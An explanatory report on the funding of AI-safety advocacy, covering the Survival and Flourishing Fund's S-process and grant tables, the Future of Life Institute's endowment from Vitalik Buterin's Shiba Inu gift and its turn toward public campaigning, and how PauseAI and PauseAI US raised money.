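SFF calls its procedure the S-process, short for "simulation process". A round takes six to eight months. Groups apply through a form that is open all year. Nonprofits need charitable status or a fiscal sponsor, and companies can apply too. The form is also a request for a speculation grant, a quick payment that most recipients get within a month of approval. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the people who approve these requests.

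A speculation grant also guarantees a place in the main round. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. SFF treats the money as an advance and deducts it from the final grant. If the grant recommended in the main round is smaller than the advance, the group keeps the full advance.

A small panel of recommenders then judges the applicants. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. The curves normally slope downwards, because a campaign's first $100,000 might pay its only organiser, while its tenth $100,000 would buy something less urgent. The recommenders meet, argue and redraw their curves.

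Tallinn also draws curves, which record how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), software then works out the grants by having the recommenders take turns. On each turn, a recommender gives to the applicant for whom the next dollar is most valuable according to that recommender's own curves. Tallinn can adjust the results at the end, and he can also make grants that the process did not endorse.

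Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has taken part in SFF four times, judges the method imperfect but good enough for people to state their real views (*Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026). He says recommenders can game the system a little, but other recommenders would notice.

SFF designed the process to favour applicants that excite at least one recommender over those that every recommender mildly likes. That should help a divisive campaign, though one enthusiastic recommender is not always enough to win a grant.

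### An invented example

In this invented example, a donor has $400,000 for two applicants, a protest campaign and a laboratory that tests AI models. Anna is keen on the campaign, and Ben thinks it is worthless. Each scores each additional $100,000 that an applicant might receive.

| | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna on the campaign | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Anna on the laboratory | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
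| Ben on the campaign | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on the laboratory | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

If the donor trusts Anna and Ben equally, each directs $200,000. Anna gives her first $100,000 to the campaign, which she scores at 9. She gives her second $100,000 to the campaign too, because she scores that grant at 7 and the laboratory's next $100,000 at 6 or less. Ben, who scores the campaign at zero, gives all of his money to the laboratory. The campaign therefore gets $200,000, whereas a committee that averaged their scores would have given it only $100,000.

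Now suppose the donor trusts Ben more and lets him direct $300,000. Anna directs the remaining $100,000 to the campaign. If Ben directs the whole sum, the campaign gets nothing, however much Anna favors it.

Anna could also pass over the campaign herself. If she had only $100,000 to direct, and scored the laboratory's next $100,000 at 10 and the campaign at 9, she would give the money to the laboratory. A real round has dozens of applicants, so a recommender can easily run out of money before reaching a group they rate highly.

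The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since reintroduced a little averaging. Its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes a simulated extra recommender whose curves are the mean of the other recommenders' curves. This simulated recommender directed $1.7 million in 2024 and $3.6 million in 2025, none of it to MIRI.

### Matching pledges

From 2025, applicants could ask for some or all of their money as a matching pledge. Each applicant chose a deadline and a rate between 0.25 and 4, and Tallinn would add that many dollars for each dollar outsiders gave, up to a limit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a pledge of $1,392,000 to MIRI at a rate of one, so MIRI had to raise the same sum elsewhere by December 31 to collect all of it. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, chose a rate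 of 0.25, so it needed almost $2.8 million from other donors to collect its full $696,000.

SFF wanted the pledges to bring in new donors and make groups less dependent on its own money. The algorithm boosted groups that chose them, to reflect the outside money they would have to raise. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended that year, or 28 per cent. They suit groups with many supporters who haven't given yet, because a group that has already raised all it can from its donors could win a large pledge and collect little of it.

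### What the advocates received

The table below shows the grants to groups that campaign for a pause, a prohibition or strong regulation. The amounts are what SFF expected to pay, including matching pledges that a group might not claim in full.

| Group | Demand | Second half of 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Pause | $20,000 | – | – |
| Elmore AI Moratorium Movement | Pause | $88,900 | – | – |
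| Colbourn AGI Moratorium | Pause | $30,000 | – | – |
| MIRI | Prohibition | – | $54,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Regulation | $600,000 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 |
| Campaign for Responsible AI | Regulation | $250,000 | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute | Regulation | – | $142,000 | $1,635,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | Regulation | – | $288,000 | – |
| Encode | Regulation | – | $50,000 | $516,000 |
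| Secure AI Project | Regulation | – | – | $520,000 |
| **All of these groups** | | **$988,900** | **$2,155,000** | **$5,050,000** |
| Whole round | | $21.29M | $19.86M | $34.92M |
| Share for all of these groups | | 4.6% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Share for pause and prohibition | | 0.7% | 0.3% | 4.6% |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety. With Encode, a youth-led group, it co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The AI Policy Institute commissions polls about AI and uses them to argue for regulation, and the Secure AI Project promotes state AI safety bills. The table includes Campaign for Responsible AI because of its name. Without it, the 2023 share would fall to 3.5 per cent.

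The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts an earlier round, in the first half of 2023, at $21 million. The grants listed in its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) include none to groups campaigning to pause or prohibit advanced AI, which is unsurprising because pause campaigns hardly existed when the round began.

Advocacy's share of a round roughly tripled between late 2023 and 2025. The increase in 2024 came mostly from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which received that year's largest recommendation. In 2025 the share going to regulation groups fell from 10.6 to 9.9 per cent, and advocacy's overall share rose only because of the grant to MIRI.

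How much the share rose also depends on who counts as an advocate. The table leaves out the Center for AI Safety's charitable arm, which does a lot of research, and groups that litigate, monitor AI companies, criticise technology more broadly or lobby on catastrophic risks in general. Adding the clearest of these borderline cases brings the advocates' share to about 11 per cent in late 2023, 21 per cent in 2024 and 17 per cent in 2025. Advocates received a larger share in 2025 than in 2023 on either count, but on the wider count their share fell between 2024 and 2025.

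Both counts are far above the CAIP staff member's guess of 2.5 per cent for the whole field. That guess covered only direct lobbying, but the regulation groups alone got about a tenth of SFF's money.

### Why so little went to pause groups

The three pause projects in the table received $138,900 in total, all from Lightspeed Grants. Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure ran this separate fast programme with different recommenders. Tallinn was Lightspeed's largest funder, and he asked SFF to include its grants in the announcement. SFF's recommenders chose their grant amounts afterwards, knowing what Lightspeed had given, and added nothing for these projects.

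Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI is among the listed recipients in 2024 or 2025. PauseAI US applied unsuccessfully in the main round of 2024. SFF doesn't publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so readers can't tell from the lists whether a missing group was rejected or never applied.

Small payments could also be missing from the lists. The totals for money SFF had paid out beyond its final recommendations, $0.85 million in 2024 and $0.59 million in 2025, cover only groups on the lists. An applicant that received a speculation grant but no recommendation would therefore be in neither the lists nor the totals. Nearly every application that SFF evaluates has received a speculation grant, so a pause group could have been paid a few thousand dollars without appearing in either.

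One enthusiastic recommender with enough money to direct can get a group funded through SFF, which makes a rejection harder to explain than one from a cautious committee. When PauseAI US failed in 2024, it may be that none of the twelve recommenders was keen enough, that the keen ones spent their share on groups they liked more, or that nobody looked closely. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, says he worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 and still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application. He relied heavily on rules of thumb, which could easily count against a small protest group with a short record.

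More money in the 2025 round would not necessarily have helped campaigns to pause or prohibit advanced AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a staff simulation of how the recommenders would have allocated another $15 million. MIRI would have received only $160,000, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund would have received $840,000, more than doubling its grant. The simulation does not suggest that a number of prohibition campaigns narrowly missed out, though a pause group with a fiscal sponsor could be hard to spot because many rows name only the charity that would receive the money.

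### Grants that nobody could apply for

In 2024 Tallinn also gave through a second channel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* describes this channel as discussions between him, two SFF advisers and a handful of anonymous voters, who approve grants on their own initiative. The committee doesn't want applications and by default doesn't answer people who propose ideas.

Its listed grants for 2024 total $16.6 million, a little less than that year's S-process round. They include $1 million for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, $300,000 for the AI Policy Institute, and $1.2 million for an AI safety project at HitRecord, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company. The list includes no campaigns to pause or prohibit advanced AI.

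A smaller 2024 round paid for research on chips that could enforce rules about their own use. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) puts the round at $4.1 million, of which $2.7 million was Tallinn's. The three channels total just under $41 million, which matches the 2024 figure in a copy of SFF's home page on Longterm Wiki. The advocacy groups in the table got about $3.5 million of the total, or 8.5 per cent.

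Including the committee's money makes the growth in SFF's support for advocacy look smoother. Advocacy received 2.3 per cent of the money from both 2023 rounds combined, 8.5 per cent in 2024 and 14.5 per cent in 2025. But support for pause and prohibition groups stayed close to zero until the MIRI grant.

### Did the freedom and fairness tracks change who was funded?

In 2024 SFF added a freedom track and a fairness track, each with three recommenders, to its main track of six, and it kept both in 2025. Freedom recommenders look for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority in governments, companies or anyone else. Fairness recommenders look for ways to use AI to empower people who have little power. Applicants can flag their work for either track, but recommenders on any track can fund any eligible applicant.

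The fairness track brought in different recipients, such as university laboratories working on responsible AI. Its panel recommended none of the groups in the table in 2024 and gave one of them $19,000 in 2025.

The freedom track mattered much more to advocates, especially in 2025. Its panel directed 23 per cent of its money that year to the groups in the table, compared with 10 per cent for the main panel. It recommended $1,561,000 for MIRI, while the main panel recommended $46,000. Almost all of Encode's grant also came from the freedom panel.

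The 2024 results don't fit well with the idea that a new theme got campaigners funded. The freedom panel already had the same theme that year and at least two of the same members, Mowshowitz and the AI ethicist Nell Watson. It gave these groups a smaller share of its money than the main panel did, and gave MIRI only $54,000.

The biggest change was in the amount of money. SFF had expected the freedom panel to direct between $2 million and $4 million in 2025, but it directed $14 million. MIRI's grant would have taken at least 39 per cent of the planned budget. Tallinn's curves help determine how much each recommender directs, so his trust in these recommenders probably mattered more than the name of their track. The new matching pledges would have helped too, since MIRI took most of its money in that form.

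Two of the main panel's six members in 2025 were Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, MIRI's chief executive and president. SFF's figures are for whole panels, so they don't show whether the two men stood aside, but if they did, MIRI lost two likely supporters. The other members would also have had less reason to fund MIRI once the freedom panel had funded it. The $46,000 is therefore poor evidence of what the main panel thought of MIRI, and the figures don't show what MIRI would have received without the separate tracks.

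None of the advocacy grants in the table drew a public objection. SFF lets recommenders disown a grant and marks the ones they disown. The only marked grant in 2024 went to a think tank that promotes new cities, and the two in 2025 went to companies.

### The 2026 round

SFF planned to announce its main recommendations for 2026 in September, but no results appear to be public as of early October. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* gave a budget of $14–28 million for the main round, including its freedom and fairness tracks, and another $6–12 million for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The top of the main range is below the $34 million SFF recommended in 2025, but that total was well above the $10–20 million it had expected to recommend that year.

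In 2026, Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, a platform that runs the S-process for other donors giving away at least $100,000 that year. Mowshowitz, one of its evaluators, reported that the first round would involve about $20 million, with recommendations due by roughly October 23. Donors can choose which evaluators to follow, bring their own, or fund a group directly. If one evaluator strongly favoured a pause campaign, another donor who trusted that evaluator could fund it even if Tallinn did not.

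## How did the Future of Life Institute turn one large gift into campaigns and grants?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) already had its own money when it called for a pause in March 2023, so it did not have to convince Open Philanthropy or an SFF recommender first. Nearly all of that money came from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave FLI a huge quantity of Shiba Inu coins, a "meme" cryptocurrency, in 2021. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* that he also sent more than 50 trillion of the coins, along with other meme tokens, to a COVID-19 relief fund in India. That whole transfer was worth an estimated $1.2 billion.

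Until then, FLI had been small. It raised between $2.1 million and $3.3 million a year from 2015 to 2019, and under $500,000 in 2020, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Elon Musk paid for its first research grants. Later donors included SFF and Open Philanthropy, which gave $1.9 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. In 2021, FLI reported contributions of $670.5 million, about 200 times as much as in its best earlier year.

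### What the coins were worth

FLI's tax filing reports a combined total of $670.5 million in gifts for 2021. Nearly all of that must be the value of Buterin's coins, because FLI's other donors had been giving comparatively little. A charity normally records a donated asset at its market price on the day it arrives.

FLI could not sell them for that much, because a very large sale of such a coin pushes its price down. It reported a loss of $123.6 million on the assets it sold in 2021. Subtracting that loss from the contributions leaves about $547 million. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* reports that Buterin later said FLI had cashed out about $500 million. He had expected it to get only $10–25 million.

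FLI lost another $150.8 million on its investments in 2022, according to its *Statements of Financial Position*. It may still have held some of the coins, or it may have put the proceeds into other assets that fell that year. If FLI had sold all the coins in 2021, it would have received about $547 million for them. If it still held many of them, it received less. Either way, about $396 million of the gift's original value remained after two years of losses.

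### A separate foundation holds the money

FLI gave away $372.7 million in 2022, but at least half of it went to organisations run by its own leaders. It used $162.6 million to set up the Lightcone Foundation, a grantmaking charity led by FLI's president, Max Tegmark, and $25 million to set up the Future of Life Foundation. (Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure is a different organisation.) *Future of Life Institute*, a summary of FLI's tax filings by the fundraising-data company Kindora, lists both grants under 2025, but the new foundations' own filings, in copies on the data sites Siviq and Cause IQ, date the grants to 2022.

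It is unclear where much of the rest went. Kindora lists about $207 million of the $389 million that FLI granted from 2022 to 2024. Most of the unlisted $182 million must have been granted in 2022, because FLI's grants in the other two years were far smaller. FLI tells applicants that it sometimes pays grants from donor-advised funds, so it may have moved a large sum into such accounts, but this is only a guess.

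Lightcone now pays for almost everything FLI does. It gave FLI $4.25 million in 2023, $21.05 million in 2024, and $45.2 million in 2025. The 2023 and 2024 amounts appear in both Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* and FLI's accounts. All other donors together gave FLI about $37,000 in 2025, less than a thousandth of what FLI spent that year.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) describes its reserves on its *Finances* page as "funds functioning as an endowment". An endowment is a pool of invested money that an organisation draws on year after year. FLI says Buterin made his gift without conditions and has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Its 2025 accounts record no fundraising activity, although its website mentions "limited fundraising".

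This arrangement gave FLI a freedom that the newer campaigns lacked. PauseAI US had to ask programme officers and recommenders for money, who could refuse. FLI gets 99 per cent of its revenue from one donor, far above the half that many of Coefficient Giving's grantees treat as a limit, but that donor is a foundation led by FLI's own president, with FLI's executive director on its board.

FLI also refuses money from governments, big technology companies and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. The rule does not exclude shareholders in these companies, such as Jaan Tallinn, a past donor to FLI and one of its five directors.

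The money may not last long at the current rate. Kindora puts Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million, probably as of the end of 2024. The 2025 payment to FLI was about a quarter of that, whereas a traditional endowment pays out roughly 5 per cent a year so that it can last indefinitely. If Lightcone earned nothing on its investments and kept paying FLI $45 million a year, it would run out of money in about four years, or sooner if it kept supporting other groups too. FLI ended 2025 with net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks.

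### How FLI's spending changed

The figures below come from the Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 and its *Financial Statements* for 2025.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to other organisations | $9.2M | $7.3M | $26.7M |
| Staff pay | $2.6M | $3.6M | $5.0M |
| Marketing and communications | $1.0M | $1.9M | $5.8M |
| Legal and professional fees | $1.9M | $2.0M | $4.4M |
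| Contracts and awards | $0.7M | $1.2M | $2.0M |
| Travel and events | $0.5M | $0.9M | $1.7M |
| Other | $0.5M | $0.6M | $0.6M |
| **Total** | **$16.3M** | **$17.4M** | **$46.2M** |

FLI's spending on marketing and communications grew six-fold from 2023 to 2025, while the rest of its spending, excluding grants, roughly doubled. Marketing and communications made up 14 per cent of non-grant spending in 2023, 18 per cent in 2024 and 30 per cent in 2025. This is the clearest sign in the accounts that FLI was turning towards the public.

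Grants also grew faster than the table suggests. FLI made a second grant to Lightcone, of $6.5 million, almost certainly in 2023. Lightcone's 2022 revenue was too small to include it, and FLI's known grants to other groups account for too much of its 2024 total for it to fit that year. Excluding that grant, FLI gave only about $2.7 million to other organisations in 2023. In 2025 it gave $26.7 million, nearly ten times as much, which would have placed it just behind Macroscopic in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

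FLI spent much less on lobbying than on reaching the public. Its American lobbying filings, all through the law firm Dentons, total about $450,000 up to March 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* records that FLI reported spending €446,619 on advocacy in 2024, including staff salaries, to the EU's transparency register. The two figures use different definitions and periods, so they can't be added to get a yearly total. FLI's 501(c)(4) arm can also lobby, and its spending would not appear in the charity's accounts.

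Tax rules give FLI a reason to spend on general advertising about AI, which does not count towards the fixed lobbying limit for charities. That limit never exceeds $1 million a year, even for a charity that spends $46 million.

### From research grants to organising

The early grant programmes of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid almost entirely for research. FLI made 34 AI safety grants in 2015 and ten more in 2018, and from 2021 it funded doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships in technical safety. Its *Grantmaking work* page still includes a passage from that period, which says the way to a good future is "not to impede the development of this new technology" but to become wiser about handling it. By October 2025, FLI was asking governments to prohibit superintelligence.

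In 2024 the Future of Life Institute's programmes still favoured research. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2026) describes ten grants of $15,000 for papers on how AI might affect poverty, health care, energy and climate change. FLI also funded six proposals to design global institutions that could govern advanced AI. It campaigned too, but mostly for regulation. It backed SB 1047, the California safety bill, and ran the Campaign to Ban Deepfakes with ControlAI, Encode and the National Organization for Women. FLI claims that this coalition was instrumental in building support for SB 1047, even though the bill was not mainly about deepfakes.

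### The 2024 programme on power concentration

The Future of Life Institute's *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* offered up to $4 million, in grants of about $100,000 to $500,000, for ways to stop AI from putting too much power in a few hands. FLI reviewed proposals from July and October 2024 and funded 13 projects.

In the call, FLI set out its own position at length, warning that governments could use AI for mass surveillance, that a few companies could become stronger than elected governments, and that superintelligent systems could take control themselves. Applicants had to accept that AI was advancing quickly and needed to be safe, but they did not have to endorse a pause. FLI discouraged projects that treated "democratization" as simply making powerful AI widely available.

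Most of the projects FLI described were research or journalism:

- *Journalism.* The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* would investigate how AI developers gain political influence. CalMatters and The Markup would track the companies' lobbying and campaign contributions.
- *Policy research.* The Institute for Security and Technology would work with the Institute for Law & AI on national security in antitrust cases. Other researchers would build an index of how AI helps authoritarian rule and review laws on mass surveillance.
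- *Technical work.* The Center for AI Safety would invite research on safeguards that users of open models can't easily remove. OpenMined would build a system that lets publishers control their data and charge AI companies for using it. Mila, a Canadian research institute, would simulate social media to test defences against manipulation.
- *Forecasting.* Formation Research would estimate the chance that AI makes a particular distribution of power permanent.

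None of this was restraint advocacy, although the investigations of AI companies could help groups that want to restrain them.

### The 2025 programme on public engagement

The Future of Life Institute's next programme, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, was much closer to campaigning. It offered up to $5 million for work with particular groups or the general public. That maximum was roughly 20 times the $240,000 that the 16 small research projects of 2024 would have cost if each had received $15,000.

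FLI said it wanted to pay for organisers because it thought many lawmakers understood the risks intellectually but didn't believe their voters were worried, and so felt too little pressure to act against the wishes of large technology companies. Visible public concern might change that, but better research would not. This reasoning is almost the reverse of Open Philanthropy's preference for talent and basic knowledge.

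Applicants sent a short letter by February 4, 2025, and FLI invited some of them to submit full proposals by March 17. Outside experts would review the proposals in confidence, and FLI planned to decide in June. It strongly preferred professional organisers who had worked with the group they wanted to reach. It also wanted timelines, measurable goals and evidence that similar campaigns had worked before. Large protests were eligible, but requests for general support for an existing organisation were unlikely to succeed, as were proposals that were too partisan.

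FLI let applicants choose their own message within limits. Projects had to fit its vision of AI as a set of tools that people control, and FLI was unlikely to fund anyone who dismissed the risks of increasingly powerful systems. A union could talk about jobs and a church about human dignity without having to call for a treaty. The programme could build a broad coalition this way, though members who joined because of jobs might not support a ban on superintelligence.

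FLI funded 14 projects and made separate institutional grants, eight of which are listed in its *2025 Grants*. The table sorts these 22 projects and grants by main audience.

| Audience | Engagement programme | Institutional grants |
|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | Work with American and other unions through the Talk to the City platform; organising with Ver.di and IG Metall in Germany and GSEE and ADEDY in Greece | – |
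| Parents and families | "Building Parent Power for AI Safety" | "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", at an institute that studies marriage and family life |
| Faith groups | Teaching materials by the Institute for Security and Technology and AI and Faith; Engaged Buddhists for Responsible AI | Organized Intelligence, based in Utah |
| Students and young people | The Catalyst Project, which also trains workers in jobs disrupted by AI; a youth-led policy framework | – |
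| Artists and their audiences | A Global Creatives AI Summit | HitRecord, for films and other content about AI |
| Campaigners against technology companies | A coalition in Sacramento; an AI Corporate Accountability Hub | – |
| The general public | A campaign against superintelligence and for a moratorium; a campaign to delay powerful AI until people can make it safe; work on the strategic risks of superhuman AI | "Unmasking AI", a journalism project |
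| Officials and experts | A dialogue between the United States, China and the EU on military AI | CARMA, a research group; the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI; the Talos Fellowship; Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme |

Only two of the 22 projects clearly promoted restraint. One aimed to prevent superintelligence and make an international moratorium on larger AI models seem normal. The other used the message "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." If both grants fell within the advertised range, they totalled between $200,000 and $1 million, a small part of the programme but more than the $138,900 that SFF announced for pause projects in late 2023. FLI has also funded PauseAI and PauseAI US, which make very similar demands.

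The published programmes explain only part of FLI's grantmaking in 2025. Even if FLI had paid out the full $9 million for power concentration and engagement that year, another $17.7 million would remain unexplained. Some of that went to the eight institutional grants, but FLI lists them without amounts and describes them as a selection. FLI's programmes clearly moved from research towards organising, but nobody outside FLI can say what share of its grants made the same shift.

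### The Statement on Superintelligence and the 2026 campaigns

FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Its call for a prohibition was signed by people who rarely agree in public, including the conservative activist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Joseph Gordon-Levitt also signed it, in the same year that FLI funded HitRecord, the company he runs.

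FLI's accounts don't list spending on the statement separately. The $5.8 million for marketing and communications in 2025 is the most FLI could have spent promoting it under that heading, but that figure covers all of FLI's publicity and may include payments to video makers. The work of finding signatories would mostly appear under staff pay or professional fees. An open letter can be cheap if the signatories are willing, so the statement may have cost a small fraction of the marketing budget.

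According to *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026), FLI's next campaign was an $8 million American advertising campaign, also called Protect What's Human, which it launched in February 2026. That is more than FLI's whole marketing budget for 2025 and more than four times its marketing budget for 2024. In one advertisement, FLI asked whether children would still grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates. In another, it praised the hands that built America and ended with "Protect what's human, regulate AI." Megan Garcia endorsed the campaign. She had sued Google and Character.AI after her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot.

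FLI used these advertisements to call for regulation, and the ones Combs describes did not mention superintelligence. FLI may have thought that messages about family life and work would persuade more people than warnings about a machine that doesn't exist yet. But if the campaign worked, it would most directly build support for rules on chatbots and children, which could pass without slowing the development of more capable models.

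In March 2026 FLI joined a wide coalition supporting *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI. Other signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, Parents RISE!, ControlAI and PauseAI. They represent many of the audiences that FLI's 2025 grants were meant to reach. This overlap suggests a consistent strategy, though it doesn't show that the grants persuaded any particular organisation to sign.

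FLI also held a Pro-Human Assembly in 2026. After the US Senate elections that November, FLI's head of US policy said in *Statement* that the "pro-human movement" was winning (Kleinman, 2026). FLI has not published what it spent on the declaration or the assembly, and its accounts for 2026 are not due until 2027.

### Buterin's objection

Buterin has since distanced himself from this use of his gift. He says FLI showed him a plan in 2021 that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true. In his view, FLI then turned to large-scale political and cultural advocacy about AI, which he had not meant to support.

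FLI gave Buterin two reasons for the change, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety*: AGI now seemed much closer than in 2021, and someone needed to counter AI companies' large lobbying budgets. Buterin replied that political campaigns with large pools of money can easily have unintended results, including fragile or authoritarian policies. According to COINTURK NEWS, he said, for example, that strict biosafety rules could lead to bans on open-source AI, and that governments could exempt their own security agencies from the rules, which might increase the danger.

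The accounts support his description of a turn towards advocacy, but FLI did not abandon the rest of the plan. Kindora's lists show that FLI and Lightcone gave about $16.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which works on the quality of public information. This was more than the combined advertised maximum of the power-concentration and engagement programmes. FLI also paid for research on the consequences of nuclear war and gave $1.1 million to launch a biodiversity project.

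Buterin can object, but he gave the money unconditionally and cannot take it back. His argument applies more strongly to a prohibition than to most of what FLI has advertised. A ban on superintelligence would require governments to monitor who trains large models and stop anyone who breaks the rules. If they exempted their own military laboratories, the ban could leave the most dangerous work to the agencies least open to inspection.

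## How did PauseAI and PauseAI US raise their money?

PauseAI and PauseAI US make the same demand but have separate leaders and bank accounts. Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as an online community of volunteers. It is now a Dutch foundation with national groups in more than 15 countries, and people often call it PauseAI Global to avoid confusion. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare researcher, began campaigning for a moratorium in the United States in 2023 and turned her project into PauseAI US.

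The table lists the gifts that can be traced to each group. It leaves out many small donations, so the rows are not yearly totals.

| Year | PauseAI | PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $20,000 from Lightspeed Grants | Personal gifts of about $400 to $10,000 each; $88,900 from Lightspeed Grants |
| 2024 | – | Probably speculation grants from SFF, amounts unknown; $100,000 through Manifund |
| 2025 | €422,961 from FLI | $200,000 from FLI (year inferred); $5,000 from a bet |
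| Year unclear | About €95,000 from Greg Colbourn; about €83,000 from Conjointly | – |

### PauseAI's donors

PauseAI had no legal form at first. According to PauseAI's *Legal Information*, it became a foundation and gained Dutch charitable status on 13 February 2024, which makes gifts tax-deductible in the Netherlands. Its first financial year ran for almost two years, to the end of 2025, so it did not have to publish an annual report until mid-2026. In the meantime, it referred donors to a page on its website that lists who gave how much.

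According to a secondhand summary of that page, PauseAI has received about €715,000 since 2023. FLI gave 59 per cent of that in a single donation in 2025. Colbourn, who pays tax in Britain, and Conjointly, a market-research company, together gave another quarter. All other donors, including Lightspeed, gave about €114,000 in total.

PauseAI's statements only partly confirm this. In June 2026 its leaders wrote that it had operated on less than $600,000 since 2023, whereas €715,000 is roughly $800,000. Both figures could be right if PauseAI hadn't spent everything it raised. But it would then have had about $200,000 left in June, and it expected to run out in October. That implies it was spending about $50,000 a month, twice what it said it needed to survive. The summary may also include money that PauseAI passed on to national groups or had not yet received.

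The FLI figure looks like $500,000 converted at about $1.18 to the euro, a rate the euro reached in the summer of 2025, when FLI was due to announce awards from its public engagement programme. The programme's limit for one project was $500,000, and PauseAI is the obvious candidate for its grant to promote an international moratorium. That the money came from this programme is a guess based on the amount, the date and the description, and FLI could have paid PauseAI in some other way.

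Before the FLI gift, PauseAI spread its money thinly across stipends for volunteers, help for national groups and the cost of events. It also makes small grants to volunteers, typically under €2,000. In late 2024, in the discussion below PauseAI US's appeal, Elmore told a donor that PauseAI had no full-time employees and that Meindertsma ran it alongside his own company. She thought putting volunteers in charge was a mistake. She was explaining why the donor should choose her group instead, and she admitted that she was biased.

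PauseAI later moved closer to her model. By early 2026 it had a paid executive team under a new chief executive, Maxime Fournes, who had campaigned full-time for two years without pay. This made the organisation more professional but also gave it salaries to fund. Its leaders said it needed at least $300,000 a year, which would pay for the executives and two training conferences. With about $1 million it could hire more organisers, a policy director and a fundraiser, so that its survival would never again depend on a single grant. With $3.5 million it could run its first paid campaigns.

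The national groups also raise their own money. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and its own staff. PauseAI UK was in a weaker position in 2026. After raising around £13,000 in two months, it had enough money left for about three months, even though it had recently helped to organise a London march of about 300 people, which it called the largest AI protest in the world.

### How Elmore got started

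Elmore left her job at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit, to campaign for a moratorium. In July 2023 she asked for funding on Manifund (2023), although she worried that political advocacy might be outside the site's scope.

She based her argument on the animal welfare movement. Groups such as The Humane League negotiate with companies over cage sizes, and she believed they succeed partly because PETA and Direct Action Everywhere publicly demand far more. In AI safety, plenty of people negotiated with companies, but almost nobody publicly demanded more. Several people had told her that they avoided upsetting AI companies because the companies might stop cooperating with groups that test their models. She thought outside pressure would strengthen those groups' position. FLI's pause letter had already persuaded her that the public would listen.

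Elmore's first money came from individuals. She recalled gifts of about $400 to $10,000 from donors connected with Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. These donors did not need a tax deduction, so they could give to her even though she had no charity. Lightspeed then also made its grant to her as an individual.

She used this money to set up two organisations. PauseAI US would be a 501(c)(3), and the PauseAI US Action Fund would be a 501(c)(4) with more freedom to lobby. The paperwork can take over a year and a half, and until it was finished she needed Manifund as a fiscal sponsor to apply to foundations.

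Elmore was also the group's only fundraiser, so applying for grants took time away from running it. Large grants are easier to win with a track record and staff, but acquiring either takes money. A few thousand dollars from an individual can be worth more to a group at this stage than it would later, because it funds the group while its founder applies for larger grants.

### The shortfall of 2024

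PauseAI US received less money in 2024 than it expected. SFF's main round that year gave it nothing, and its next appeal on Manifund was subtitled "SFF main round did us dirty!" By November it had only enough money to last until the end of the year. Elmore has since named SFF as one of the group's funders, most likely referring to speculation grants rather than the main round.

SFF did not publish its reasons, but the AI Safety and Governance Fund, another group that wanted to reach the public, described the feedback it got from an SFF round at about the same time. Two recommenders evaluated it favourably, but it apparently received nothing beyond its speculation grant. One reviewer feared that it would bring too many newcomers into effective altruism who didn't understand the arguments, and preferred to fund other groups first. A recommender with that fear would probably have liked a protest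 group even less, though nobody has shown that this fear affected SFF's decision on PauseAI US.

The November appeal asked for $150,000 to keep the group going until the middle of 2025. It included an unusually plain budget:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Salaries | $260,000 |
| Events | $7,500–15,000 |
| Other running costs | About $24,000 |
| **Total** | **$291,500–299,000** |

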